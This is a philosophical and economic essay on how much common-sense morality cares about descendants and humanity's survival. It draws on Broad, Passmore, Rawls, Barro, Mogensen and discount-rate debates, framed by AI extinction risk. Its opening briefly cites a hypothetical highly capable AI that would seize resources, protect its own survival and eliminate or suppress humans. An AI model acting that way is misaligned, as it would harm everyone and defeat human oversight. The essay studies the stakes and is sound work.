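# Concern for Descendants and Humanity's Continuation in Common-Sense Morality

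## What human extinction costs on present-person and longtermist accounts

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Permanent disempowerment is a future in which humans survive but have lost control over their collective future for good. Researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) worry about both. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) describes a machine far more capable than people at almost every task, which would have an incentive to gather resources, head off threats to its survival, and so "eliminate or permanently suppress" human beings. In *The Case for Longtermism*, an essay for the New York Times, MacAskill compares disempowerment to the situation of chimpanzees, which survive but have very little power over their own future. Forecasts often combine the two outcomes. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman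 and Thornley) cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent put the probability of AI causing one or the other at 5%.

How bad these outcomes would be depends on who counts. Shulman and Thornley give two reasons for fearing a global catastrophe: it could kill billions of people, and it could prevent an enormous number of later people from living. A present-person view judges an outcome only by its effects on people alive now, including children, so only the first reason applies. On a longtermist view, the interests and existence of people in the far future weigh heavily in what we should do now. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, define longtermism roughly as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Greaves and MacAskill defend the stronger claim that the most important feature of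 our actions today is their impact on the far future, meaning anything beyond about a hundred years.

### The size of the gap

*The future is vast* (Our World in Data, 2022) estimates how many people could still be born if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammalian species, about a million years. Humans have existed for some 200,000 years, which leaves 800,000, or about 9,100 successive lifetimes if the average life lasts 88 years. If world population settles at 11 billion, about 100 trillion people would be born in that time. That is about 12,600 for each of the 7.95 billion people alive in 2022.

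Our World in Data presents its figure of 100 trillion future births as an illustration, not a prediction. A steady population of one billion would reduce the total to 9.1 trillion. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, also arrives at 100 trillion, as the minimum one should expect if humanity never leaves Earth. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper reaches the same expected number by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the billion years for which Earth may stay habitable, with ten billion lives a century. The Our World in Data figure counts births in one scenario in which humanity survives, while the other two average over scenarios, but the order of magnitude is enough here. It excludes space settlement and conscious machines, which raise Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate to 10²⁴.

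Greaves and MacAskill calculate that, if there are 100 trillion future lives, lowering the risk of near-term extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. The same reduction is worth as much as saving about 80 lives if only the eight billion people now living are counted.

A difference of that size can reverse a decision about money. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would have a 1% chance of averting one that would otherwise happen. On the 100 trillion figure, every $100 does as much good as saving 100 lives. If only living people count, $100 saves 0.008 lives. Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark for near-term good is insecticide-treated bednets against malaria, which save 0.025 lives per $100. A donor with a present-person view should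 therefore buy nets, while a longtermist donor should fund the work on AI catastrophe instead.

The 0.1% is deliberately low, however. Using the survey's 5% instead raises the present-person figure to 0.4 lives per $100, well above the figure for the nets. That is too high, since the 5% includes disempowerment, which people might survive, and since many people alive today will have died of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century. Still, it shows why a present-person view need not lead to complacency. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do much more about catastrophic risk even if future generations do not matter at all. The two views differ most over small risks and large sacrifices. Shulman and Thornley point out that the longtermist argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive for minuscule reductions in risk, and they doubt that voters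 would accept this.

### Common-sense morality

Most people hold neither view in its pure form. Common-sense morality, meaning the moral beliefs most people act on, includes special duties to family and limits on what strangers can demand. In his 1942 essay *Certain Features in Moore's Ethical Doctrines*, the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad contrasted it with a doctrine he called neutralism. Neutralists believe that each person's basic duty is to maximise the balance of good over bad experiences among all conscious beings, present and future, and that it makes no difference in itself whose experiences they are. Greaves and MacAskill's working assumption, that the value of an outcome is its total welfare, is a related view.

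Broad thought that ordinary people would reject pure egoism at once and would also resist neutralism. He called their ideal "self-referential altruism", meaning concern for others that extends widely but is stronger for those connected to oneself. He pictured each person at the centre of concentric circles. Parents, children, close friends and benefactors are in the innermost circle, people with a moderate claim come next, and the outermost circle contains all the people and animals to whom one owes only what he called common humanity.

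For Broad, my obligation to one person is stronger, or more urgent, than my obligation to another if I may rightly secure a certain minimum of well-being for the first before I begin to consider the second. The higher that minimum, the more urgent the obligation. How much I should sacrifice for someone also depends on which circle they are in. Broad thought a parent should be ready to give up a good deal for a quite moderate gain to a child, but that nobody has a duty to give up much of their own well-being even for a substantial gain to a stranger. He did not assign numbers to the circles, though some later writers have assigned them to later generations.

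Philosophers now call giving extra weight in this way partiality. They call the reasons for it agent-relative because those reasons depend on a particular person's own ties. Broad's point was that most people think parents have a duty to look after their own children because of the relationship itself. A neutralist can also approve of parents doing this, but on the ground that parents know their children best and that the arrangement does the most good overall.

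He did not claim that most people are therefore right. He suggested that societies whose members sacrifice themselves for their own group, but not for outsiders, would tend to outlast societies of neutralists, and that partial morality would therefore seem self-evident to most people even if neutralism were true. So describing how much people already care about the future does not settle how much they ought to care.

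Broad's account also leaves open where later generations belong. The people he listed in the inner circle all exist already. He thought that individuals also have duties to some groups as wholes, above all the nation, and a nation outlives its members. But a stranger in 2326, if one exists, will not be the parent, child or benefactor of anyone alive today, and at first sight belongs in the outermost circle.

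### Three groups of people

That last condition matters a great deal. Talk of "our children and future generations" tends to treat three groups as one, and it helps to separate them.

Children already alive are the easiest case, because a present-person view counts them in full. Most of them can expect to live into the next century, as Our World in Data notes, so the view extends past 2100. A mother who fears what AI will do to the world her five-year-old grows up in doesn't need a theory of future generations to justify her concern. Her partiality may motivate her more strongly than fear for herself would, but it doesn't change how many people the view counts.

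Another category is people who will exist whatever we do. If a government has to choose between two burial sites for nuclear waste, people will be living in the country 300 years from now under either plan. Strictly speaking, hardly any particular individual fits this category, because, as Greaves and MacAskill mention, even trivial actions tend to affect who exists far into the future. If a couple conceives at a different moment because their evening changed, they have a different child, who later has different children. Most people think the two plans can still be compared, because somebody will be living there either way. Greaves and MacAskill dismiss as implausible the theories on which two outcomes can't be compared whenever different people live in them.

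Finally, there are people whose existence depends on our choice, such as the third child a couple is still deciding whether to have.

Extinction kills the living children along with everyone else, and it prevents both of the other groups from ever existing. We can say that someone will be alive in 2326 only if we assume that humanity lasts. If extinction is a possible result of what we do, no one who would live after it will exist "whatever we do", so every later person belongs to the group whose existence depends on our choice.

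It seems fairer to read the present-person view as covering whoever is alive when a catastrophe comes, rather than only today's population. About 140 million children are born each year, so a catastrophe ten years from now would strike some 1.4 billion children who are not yet alive and who will be born whether or not anyone prevents the catastrophe. A view tied strictly to today's population would leave out their deaths, and few people would want to defend that.

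For those who would only have lived afterwards, the difficulty is deeper. On what philosophers call a person-affecting approach, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Greaves and MacAskill accept that, in the spirit of this approach, premature extinction is in itself at worst neutral, since nobody ever exists who is worse off for not having lived. (The deaths of the last generation are bad for that generation, of course.)

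Permanent disempowerment differs from extinction because there will still be people in 2326 if humans survive under the control of machines, and their lives may go much worse than they otherwise would have. Greaves and MacAskill similarly argue that a large population will exist whether or not AI takes over, and that the question is how well its members will live. The population they have in mind could consist largely of conscious machines, which not everyone will care about in the same way, but the argument here depends only on some human generations continuing.

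### Wanting future people to live well, and wanting there to be any

Conditional concern is easy to confuse with concern for continuation. Conditional concern is wanting future people to live well if they exist, without any view on whether they should exist. Concern for continuation is wanting there to be future people at all.

People can want to protect future generations from harm without caring whether those generations exist. Greaves and MacAskill name nuclear waste, along with climate change, as one of the rare matters on which people do think centuries ahead. A woman might campaign for stronger storage casks because a leak could poison whoever lives nearby in 300 years. If she learned that humanity would have died out by then, she would lose that reason, because a leak would poison nobody. She might be appalled by the news or indifferent to it. Either reaction would be consistent with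 her reason for campaigning, so the campaign is not evidence that she wants there to be people in 300 years.

The same test applies to MacAskill's central longtermist claim that "the idea that future people count is common sense". Suppose a hiker drops a glass bottle on a trail and leaves the shards, and a child later cuts herself on them. MacAskill argues that it does not matter whether this happens in a week, a decade or a century. This is persuasive as a claim about common sense. Hardly anyone would excuse the hiker because the child was not yet alive when the bottle broke. The example also counts against pure time preference, which gives less weight to well-being merely because it occurs later.

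But in MacAskill's example, a child later walks the trail. If no one ever walks it again, the glass harms no one, so extinction would prevent the harm as surely as sweeping up the glass would. MacAskill has shown that common sense includes concern for future people on the condition that they will exist. When he adds that they "will exist", he assumes that humanity won't go extinct.

Even if future people count, it does not follow that they count equally. Our World in Data describes longtermism as the idea that people in the future matter just as much as people alive today, and the bottle example does not establish that. Most of us think we should not leave broken glass for strangers to step on, but would still do far more for our own children than for those strangers. The concern we owe to people in Broad's outermost circle is enough to explain the hiker's duty. MacAskill allows in the same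 essay that people may care more about their contemporaries, provided they do not ignore their descendants.

Another of his thought experiments is closer to the question of humanity's continuation. Imagine living through every human life, past and future, in order of birth. Even if humanity lasted only as long as a typical mammal species, with a tenth of today's population, 99.5% of your life would lie ahead, and extinction now would be like dying in infancy. This vivid picture depends on one continuous person who loses those years, and no such person exists in the real case. For a reader who doubts that it is bad for possible people never to live, this is a different case, because someone already alive dies young.

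Some longtermists would accept conditional concern. Southan (2022), in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, notes that it is controversial whether adding good lives to the world is good in itself, and that Greaves and MacAskill can also base their case on how well future people fare, given that they exist. This version of the case fits the examples of the bottle and the casks. It gives strong grounds for preventing permanent disempowerment, but on extinction it adds little to a present-person view.

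The disputed premise about extinction is that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Shulman and Thornley think many people reject this premise. They describe most people's concern for the existence of future generations as limited, but do not say that people have none. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has conjectured that people would lose confidence in the value of much of what they do if they knew humanity would soon end. Concern for the existence of future people also appears in ordinary family life. A couple in their sixties who hope for grandchildren want some people to exist who do not exist yet, and they would not be consoled by hearing that any grandchildren they did have would be safe from harm.

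## Care for children, grandchildren and the chain of families

A hope for grandchildren usually starts from love for a child who already exists. The Australian philosopher John Passmore thought such love could connect us to people whom nobody now alive will meet. In *Man's Responsibility for Nature* (1974), he described a chain of love in which parents care for their children, who grow up to care for their own, and so on, without anyone having to love a stranger born centuries from now. Grey (2004) recalls in an obituary that Passmore saw an urgent need to change how people treat the environment but had little sympathy for calls to rebuild ethics from the ground up. The chain of love fits that outlook because it relies on an affection most parents already have.

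The chain of families might work like a relay, in which each generation looks after the next and leaves the rest to its successors. Or concern might carry over to later generations. A mother wants her daughter's life to go well, and it will go badly if the daughter's children suffer, so the mother already has a reason to care how those children fare. The difference matters for harms that take a long time to arrive. Suppose a cask of nuclear waste will hold for 200 years and then leak. In a relay, six generations can each look after their children without anyone replacing the cask. If concern carries over, people alive today have some reason, perhaps a faint one, to build a better cask.

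Howarth (1992), in *Intergenerational justice and the chain of obligation*, replaced the love in Passmore's account with duty. He argued that we must provide for the children alive today, who will have to provide for their own children, and so on. Such a duty also binds people who feel no particular affection. It seems to require adults to think at least two generations ahead, because they would fail their children by leaving them unable to provide for the next generation.

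### Rawls's heads of families

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, the American philosopher John Rawls gave the first systematic account of obligations to future people within a theory of justice. In the revised edition of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it, including their class, their talents and even their generation. He called this imagined situation the original position.

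Saving for later generations raises a problem for Rawls's account of how people would choose principles of justice. He counted as saving not only money but also investment in machinery and education, and the knowledge and culture on which just institutions depend. The people choosing the principles all belong to the same generation, but they do not know which one. Nothing they agree on can change whether their predecessors saved for them, so if they care only about their own interests, they have no reason to save for those who come later. Including every generation that will ever live in the discussion could avoid this problem, but Hubin notes in *Justice and Future Generations* that Rawls thought this stretched fantasy too far.

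In 1971 Rawls solved the problem by changing what the parties care about. They choose as heads of families, or as representatives of family lines, with ties of sentiment between successive generations. To settle on a rate of saving, a father weighs what he would set aside for his sons and grandsons against what he would feel entitled to claim from his own father and grandfather. Since he doesn't know which generation he is in, he has to be able to accept the answer whether his society is rich or poor. Rawls expected poor societies to save little and wealthier ones to save more. Once just institutions were secure, a generation would only have to maintain them.

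The assumption gave the parties a reason to save, but it fit poorly with Rawls's statement that a conception of justice should not presuppose "extensive ties of natural sentiment". Feminist critics, including Susan Moller Okin, objected that a party who represents a whole family overlooks injustice within it. The revised edition keeps the family assumption and adds the condition that the parties must wish all earlier generations had followed whatever principle they adopt. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls still thought the family assumption reasonable but relied on this condition alone, which secured saving without changing the parties' motives.

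With that change, Rawls's argument no longer rests on anything like parental love. Care for one's family is partial and weakens with distance, but the condition he kept requires each generation to treat its successors, however distant, as it wants its predecessors to have treated it. This is a requirement of fairness, and it goes well beyond the partial concern Broad described. However, both versions of the argument assume that there will be successors and address how much to leave them, so neither gives a reason to bring later generations about.

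### A weight for each generation

Economists have a more exact version of the chain. The American economist Robert Barro used it in *Are Government Bonds Net Wealth?* (1974). Suppose a government borrows now and taxes a later generation to repay the debt. Parents who care enough about their children will save the extra money and leave it to them, so the borrowing makes nobody feel richer. In its simplest form, the idea is

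V(t) = u(t) + βV(t+1)

Here u(t) is how well generation t's own life goes, and V(t) is its well-being in a wider sense that includes its concern for its children. The weight β, a number between 0 and 1, is how much parents care about their children's V compared with their own lives. Parents in this model care about V(t+1), not just u(t+1). They care about everything that matters to their children, and that includes the grandchildren. Substituting the same formula for V(t+1), then for V(t+2) and so on, gives

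V(0) = u(0) + βu(1) + β²u(2) + β³u(3) + …

Generation n therefore has weight βⁿ. If β is less than 1, the weights of all descendants add up to β/(1 − β), even if the family line never ends.

| Weight relative to the parent's own life | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Grandchildren | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Great-grandchildren | 0.125 | 0.73 |
| Tenth generation | 0.001 | 0.35 |
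| All descendants | 1 | 9 |
| All descendants after the children | 0.5 | 8.1 |

The last row applies to a parent whose children are alive but whose grandchildren are not yet born, because a present-person view already counts living children in full. At β = 0.5, all the unborn generations together matter half as much to this parent as the parent's own life, and at β = 0.9 they matter about eight times as much as that life.

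Both totals are far below what impartial counting would give. Our World in Data's illustration has about 12,600 future people for each person alive in 2022, though the comparison is rough because the people alive in any one year belong to several generations. But the total depends heavily on β. At 0.99 it rises to 99, and at 1 it has no limit, because every generation then counts as much as the first. Someone who starts from concern for family can end up close to a longtermist view if that concern hardly fades from one generation to the next.

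Most grandparents love their grandchildren directly, and not only because their children do. Suppose a grandmother gives her daughter a weight of 0.5 and her grandson 0.5 as well, instead of the 0.25 he would get if she cared about him only through her daughter. The daughter gives the boy half the weight she gives herself. The grandmother would then like her daughter to set aside more for him than the daughter will choose to. HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice* describes a similar but longer case, in which the first generation plans how much everyone should consume and the third drops the plan. Even sincere concern for remote descendants can fail to benefit them, because the generations in between have their own priorities.

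Applying the formula to extinction requires the further assumption that a life that never exists counts as zero, like a life with nothing good in it. If every generation's life is worth 1 and β is 0.9, a parent at the start of an endless line has a V of 10, while a parent in the last generation has a V of 1, so ending the line appears to lower V by 9. But a parent with only conditional concern could refuse to assign any number to generations that never exist. The formula describes how much people care about the descendants they will have, so it does not establish that they want to have any.

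### Evidence from bequests

Bequests seem an obvious way to estimate β, since people who plan to leave money go without something for the sake of those who outlive them. Kopczuk and Lupton (2007), in *To Leave or Not to Leave*, studied 1,126 single, retired households in the United States, all born in 1923 or earlier. They calculated each household's spending between 1995 and 2000 by subtracting what it saved from its income. They then compared this with a model's predictions for people of the same wealth, income and life expectancy, with and without a desire to leave money. They needed the model because people who die sooner than they expected leave money without meaning to. Earlier work had assumed that only people with children have a bequest motive, but Kopczuk and Lupton instead estimated each household's probability of having one from its spending.

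About three-quarters of the households behaved as if they wanted to leave a bequest, and this wish reduced their spending by about a quarter. Kopczuk and Lupton estimate that households like these will leave 78% of their wealth, just over half of it because they want to. So far, this evidence seems to support the idea of a chain of love.

But having children made surprisingly little difference. The estimated probability of a bequest motive was 79% for people with children and 63% for people without, and the effect of having children was significant only at the 10% level. People without children put their chance of leaving more than $10,000 at 39%, slightly above the 36% reported by people with children. A 1996 survey by Laitner and Juster, which Kopczuk and Lupton cite, found a wider gap among members of a pension fund for American teachers and academics. In that survey, 45% of those with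 children said they wanted to leave a bequest, compared with 23% of those without. Having grandchildren raised the estimated probability of a bequest motive by about 25 percentage points, which fits the idea of a chain of families, but the result was not statistically significant.

Even a clear link between children and bequests would not be enough to confirm Barro's formula, which also predicts that parents who care how well their children live will give more to a child who is struggling and less to one who is doing well. Kopczuk and Lupton found hints of this in their data, but none were significant, and the earlier studies they review mostly count against it. Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff (1997) found that parents did not cut back their gifts when a child's long-run income rose. Wilhelm (1996) linked the tax returns of parents and children to the parents' estate records, and the results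 did not fit the prediction that bequests make up for differences between children. Kopczuk and Lupton think that most people who want to die with money want it for reasons of their own, but they acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a wish to leave money from a wish to hold it for status.

These findings make it unwise to estimate β from people's wills, but they do not show that parents care little for their children. When a parent dies at 85, the children may be nearly 60, and much of what the parent did for them happened decades earlier. A mother who expects her children to be richer than she is may love them dearly and leave them nothing. Kopczuk and Lupton also found that the bequest motive had almost no effect on spending in households with little wealth. Since most heirs are already alive, a will is also poor evidence of concern for later generations.

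### People without children, and descendants in common

About 18% of the households in Kopczuk and Lupton's sample had no children. A chain that runs only through parenthood leaves them out, along with parents whose children never have any. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, suggests that their nephews and nieces can take the place of children. He counts as kinship whatever relationships people recognise within a family, so the tie need not be genetic. This still leaves out someone with no siblings or other close family. Howarth's duty fits such cases better, since the adults of a society can share the job of providing for its children. The 63% in Kopczuk and Lupton's study may also mean that many people without children care what happens after they die, although it does not show whom they want to benefit.

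Another difficulty is that family lines soon merge. A person has two parents, four grandparents and, ten generations back (about 300 years, at 30 years to a generation), 1,024 places on the family tree. A descendant of yours ten generations from now could therefore also descend from 1,023 of your contemporaries, nearly all of them strangers to you. Going back 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, the tree has about 8.6 billion places, more than the number of people now alive, so the same ancestors must each fill many places.

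This makes it harder to see remote descendants as special. If you and each of your descendants have two children, you could have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation. At β = 0.9, that generation has a total weight of 0.35, or about 0.0003 per person. A weight that small barely amounts to family feeling, so a descendant this remote seems to belong with the strangers in Broad's outermost circle and to have the same claim on us as they have.

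But because families mix, people who care about their own descendants also have reason to protect other people's. Nobody can secure a decent world for their own tenth generation without securing it for many other people's. A grandfather who wanted only his own line to survive an AI catastrophe would still have to want a wider population to survive it, because his great-grandchildren would need people to marry.

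Mogensen goes further and argues that the present generation as a whole may have family reasons to care about later ones. In his example, Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger to both women are drowning. The women can save two of the three, but only by acting together. Neither woman has a special reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, yet together they have most reason to save the two children. Similarly, every human being born in the future will descend from people now alive, so no one in later generations is a stranger to the world community as a whole. Mogensen has in mind problems that need international coordination, such as climate change and risks from AI.

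The example is persuasive, but he admits that extending it from two mothers to the whole world is not straightforward. A group is not anyone's mother, so we cannot simply assume that it shares a parent's reason because she belongs to it. It is also unclear whether a reason the group has would bind each of its members. If the argument works, it supports a treaty on AI more directly than it supports a private donation.

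### Love for people who do not exist yet

The most serious difficulty in applying Passmore's chain to extinction is that love seems to need someone to love. A father can love his daughter, but not, in the same sense, a grandson she may never have. If the boy is born, the father will have every reason to help him, but that is not a reason to want him to be born. On this understanding, the chain consists entirely of concern that is conditional on people being born, and an event that prevented all future births would not leave anyone without that concern.

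Parents want their children to be able to have families and projects of their own, and this wish comes from love for a child who already exists. In *The chain of love and duty*, Gheaus (2017) makes a related argument about justice. Every child has a right to adequate prospects in life. If a good life can depend on the chance to raise children, then we owe today's children the possibility of bringing a new generation into existence in suitable circumstances. The people with this claim are alive now, so the argument does not depend on anyone being wronged by never existing.

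The argument can also be repeated for each later generation. Suitable circumstances for raising children would presumably include the children's own chance to raise children in suitable circumstances. Taken strictly, though, this implies that we cannot have adequate lives, because humanity will end some day. The last generation cannot have children, so on this view its members cannot have adequate lives. Their parents therefore could not have had children in suitable circumstances, and the same problem applies to every earlier generation, including ours. A workable version has to treat raising children as one important good among others, which people can miss and still live well, as many do.

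Understood that way, the reply adds less to a present-person view than it seems to, because it counts only benefits to people already alive. If AI killed everyone in 2040, a woman of 30 would lose the children she hoped for, but a present-person view already counts that loss as part of losing the rest of her life, so it would be a mistake to count it again. The reply matters more where people survive but cannot have children, or have lost so much control over their future that they would not want them. In those cases it identifies a harm to living people that a count of deaths would not include.

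A daughter's projects may extend concern beyond her own relatives. If she spends her life on medical research, her work depends on there being future patients, who need not be her descendants. Parental love itself doesn't extend as far. The couple in their sixties who hope for grandchildren might be content with two healthy ones. They would want those two to have the chance of a family, and they may feel something for the generation after that. It would be strange for them to say that their hopes had been disappointed because the family line ended in the year 3000.

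## Moderate views that give weight to a few later generations

Moderate views give weight to the next few generations but little or none to distant ones. Someone with such a view might hope for healthy grandchildren but have no wishes about the year 3000. The weight may shrink a little with each generation, or stay level for a few generations and then drop to zero. Economists have used shrinking weights for almost a century because they often have to compare costs today with benefits that arrive long after the people who paid for them have died.

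### The Ramsey formula

Their standard tool is the social discount rate, the lowest riskless return that makes a project worth doing when people pay for it by consuming less now. The usual formula goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate and g is the yearly growth rate of consumption. Eta (η) is how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as people grow richer, which many economists also treat as a measure of aversion to inequality between generations. Delta (δ) is the rate of pure time preference, the yearly percentage by which the weight of someone's well-being falls merely because it comes later.

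Small differences in δ matter a great deal over long periods. Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year and η is 1. If δ is 1.5%, then r is 3.5%, and a benefit worth $1 million a century from now justifies spending about $32,000 today. If δ is 0.1%, then r is 2.1%, and the same benefit justifies spending about $125,000.

These two values of δ come from a dispute over climate policy. The American economist William Nordhaus used 1.5%, while Nicholas Stern, who led a review of the economics of climate change for the British government, used 0.1%. Nordhaus attributed Stern's low figure to the British utilitarian tradition, but *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿* points out that Rawls, a leading critic of utilitarianism, also saw no grounds for pure time preference. Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible".

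Stern's 0.1% discount rate represents the chance that humanity dies out in any given year, which adds up to nearly 10% over a century. It doesn't reflect a preference for the present, and future people who do exist get full weight. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, explain that such a rate should include only background risk, which the decision being made cannot affect. A government deciding whether to fund work on AI safety should therefore not discount the benefits by the risk the work is meant to reduce. It should count that risk among the harms of doing nothing.

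The ηg part of the formula matters less for extinction, where the dispute is mostly about δ. An extra dollar may do little for people much richer than we are, but it doesn't follow that their existence matters less.

### What the weights add up to

The table shows how much weight different moderate views would give to the whole future. It assumes generations 30 years apart, equally large and equally well off, and sets the weight of the present generation at 1. The figures are this report's own calculations, not estimates from the literature.

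| How weight changes | Next generation | Fourth generation | Tenth generation | All later generations together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves with each generation | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Falls by 1.5% a year | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 1.8 |
| Falls by 0.1% a year | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 33 |
| Full for three generations, then none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The first row gives the same total as Barro's chain of parental concern with a β of 0.5. At 1.5% a year, the weights never reach zero, but about three-quarters of the total goes to the first three generations. The view in the last row gives no weight to anyone after those three, yet it gives the future more total weight than discounting at 1.5% does.

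Stern treats the 0.1% as a yearly risk of extinction. If that risk never changes, we should expect about a thousand more years, or 33 later generations, each of which counts in full. If humanity got through a dangerous century and the risk then fell, the expected number would be much higher. Stern's position is therefore close to a longtermist view combined with a pessimistic forecast of how long humanity will survive.

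At 1.5% or with a three-generation cut-off, the future would be worth only a few times as much as the present generation, and less once we leave out the living children whom a present-person view already counts.

### Discounting for kinship

Most moral philosophers think the rate of pure time preference (δ) should be zero. The political philosopher Simon Caney argues that the time at which a person lives is the wrong kind of fact to affect their entitlements, because it doesn't make them more deserving, make their needs less pressing, or lower their moral status.

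Mogensen replies that caring less about someone need not involve a judgement about their moral status. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think other people have lower moral status or that everyone else ought to put her first. His reasons for favouring her are agent-relative. If such reasons can justify favouring a wife over a stranger, they might also justify favouring near generations over remote ones.

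He calls the resulting view discounting for kinship. We may give each later generation less weight because it is less closely related to us. Time matters only as a rough proxy for distance in the family tree, and it works well enough because our grandchildren cannot all be born before our children.

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit accepted in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981) that common sense gives special weight to our children and somewhat less to their children. But he thought family ties made no difference when our acts might inflict severe harm. He also thought the discount for later generations should level off, whereas an ordinary discount rate keeps reducing the weight of later effects forever. He allowed that effects on our children should perhaps concern us more than effects on our grandchildren, but doubted that effects on the fifth generation should concern us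 more than effects on the sixth.

Mogensen thinks Parfit is mistaken about grave harms. Many people would turn a runaway trolley away from five strangers and towards one. If the one were their own child, they would have a much stronger reason not to, and some philosophers think it would be wrong to turn it. He adds that the idea of inflicting harm is hard to apply to remote generations. A large policy changes who is born, so in a few centuries there may be nobody who is worse off than they would have been without it. He doesn't conclude that the well-being of remote generations is unimportant.

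The trolley case shows that family ties can strengthen a reason against harming someone, but not that a stranger's protection weakens with distance. If a company buries waste that will poison a village in 300 years, the directors' having no close relatives there is a poor excuse. Parfit was right that some protection against harm should remain however remote the victims are, even if he was wrong that kinship never adds to it.

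Mogensen largely accepts the point about levelling off. The special weight we give our descendants comes on top of the concern we owe to everybody, so that ordinary concern remains when the family tie has faded completely. It would be odd to care less about a remote descendant than about a stranger alive today.

Mogensen tests whether kinship can justify discounting. At a constant discount rate of 1.5% a year, the well-being of people 500 years from now has a weight of about 1/1,710. To justify that weight by kinship, we would have to prefer a benefit to one of us over the same benefit to each of 1,710 living strangers. He finds this "an excessive degree of clan loyalty" and suggests that the weight should never fall below 1/500. At 1.5% a year, the weight reaches 1/500 in a little over 400 years. If it halves with each generation, it is below 1/500 by the ninth generation.

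Even a floor of 1/500 greatly increases the totals. If humanity lasts another 800,000 years, as in Our World in Data's illustration, there will be almost 27,000 more generations. At 1/500 each, they add about 53 to the total. If humanity lasts a billion years, they add about 67,000. So a view that looks moderate over ten generations is close to longtermism over thousands. Mogensen acknowledges this, and says that discounting for kinship doesn't rule out very great sacrifices by people alive today.

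Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, also argues that appealing to kinship does not help resist longtermism. We ought to care considerably about strangers, and if we could help a quadrillion living strangers, that would seem more urgent than almost anything else. Kinship never gives us a reason to care less about our descendants than about strangers. The same holds for discounting based on gratitude or friendship.

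### Whose descendants?

Kinship is also limited because it covers only some people. Suppose a Norwegian with no relatives in Bangladesh can pay either for clean water there now or for cuts in emissions that will protect people there in a century. Both groups are strangers to her, so kinship gives her no reason to prefer the earlier one. Mogensen notes that many real choices about climate policy have this form. And because people have different relatives, kinship doesn't give a society a single δ to use.

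He answers by taking the point of view of present humanity as a whole. As he argued with the case of the two mothers, no future human being is a stranger to present humanity. The next generation is more closely related to it than the tenth is, so a single set of weights makes sense, at least for a climate treaty or an international agreement on AI.

Mogensen argues that taking that point of view doesn't remove the floor, even if the present generation as a whole has no living strangers whose claims could set a minimum for its descendants. He credits the philosopher Alex Dietz with the argument. We might have discovered human beings living on another planet, and we would have owed them some concern. It is an accident that there are none, and such an accident can't make it acceptable to neglect our own descendants, so the floor stays roughly where it was.

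Mogensen concludes that morality requires some partiality to closer relatives but permits far more. Most people think a mother may buy her daughter an expensive present even when a cheap one would please her nearly as much and the difference in price could help children in extreme poverty. In effect, she may count her daughter's interests hundreds or thousands of times more heavily than theirs, though few people think she has to. If Mogensen is right, discounting for kinship is mostly optional, and a generation that chose to give its remote descendants more weight would not be failing its children.

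### Shared communities and closeness in time

Several other philosophers have looked for a relationship that weakens over time. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, groups Mogensen's view with that of the communitarian philosopher Avner de-Shalit. De-Shalit holds that we should give priority to people nearer in time to the extent that they are more likely to belong to our moral community. Moral similarity holds this community together across generations.

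This has some advantages over kinship. A teacher without children can belong to such a community and care about its later members. How quickly concern fades also depends on history. It may fade slowly while a society keeps its institutions and ideals, and much faster after a revolution. A change in values therefore matters more than any fixed number of years, and no single δ could accurately represent how concern fades.

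But communities also divide people who are alive now. A devout farmer may have more in common with his village a hundred years from now than with a secular banker in the nearest city. If shared values were all that counted, he would have to give the banker less weight than the later villagers. And he owes something to people outside his community, so this view also needs a minimum level of concern for them.

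Lloyd observes that Mogensen and de-Shalit both use time as an imperfect proxy for something else. He defends the bolder claim that closeness in time always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. In his main example, a woman will spend the rest of her life in a bunker with two missile launchers. One missile will kill 5,000 people in a town in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 people in another town in 70 years. She can stop only one. Lloyd reports that many people he has asked would stop the first.

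That answer is compatible with a low discount rate. Any rate above about 0.26% a year makes 6,000 deaths in 70 years count for less than 5,000 deaths now. Applying that rate indefinitely would give all later generations together a weight of about 12 in the table above, much more than the 1.8 from Nordhaus's figure.

Lloyd's explanation starts from what people can influence. The woman in the bunker and the people in the first town can affect almost everything that happens over the next 70 years. When the second town's missile arrives, the people there won't be able to affect any of it. Lloyd thinks that people who share the same span of events share a moral burden, and that this tie creates special duties between them, as friendship does.

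Beard and Kaczmarek wonder why burdens that people could share should matter more than those they actually share. Lloyd says that the tie can hold only between beings capable of moral action, because only they have duties. This is also awkward, since it would presumably exclude babies, to whom most people feel their strongest duties.

Riedener offers a case against the view that time matters in itself. Suppose the universe will freeze at midnight for a thousand years without anyone noticing. You would still have as much reason as before to buy your partner a present for their birthday "tomorrow". Lloyd might answer that nothing happens in the frozen years that anyone could influence. That seems reasonable, but it suggests that the events that separate two people matter, rather than the time.

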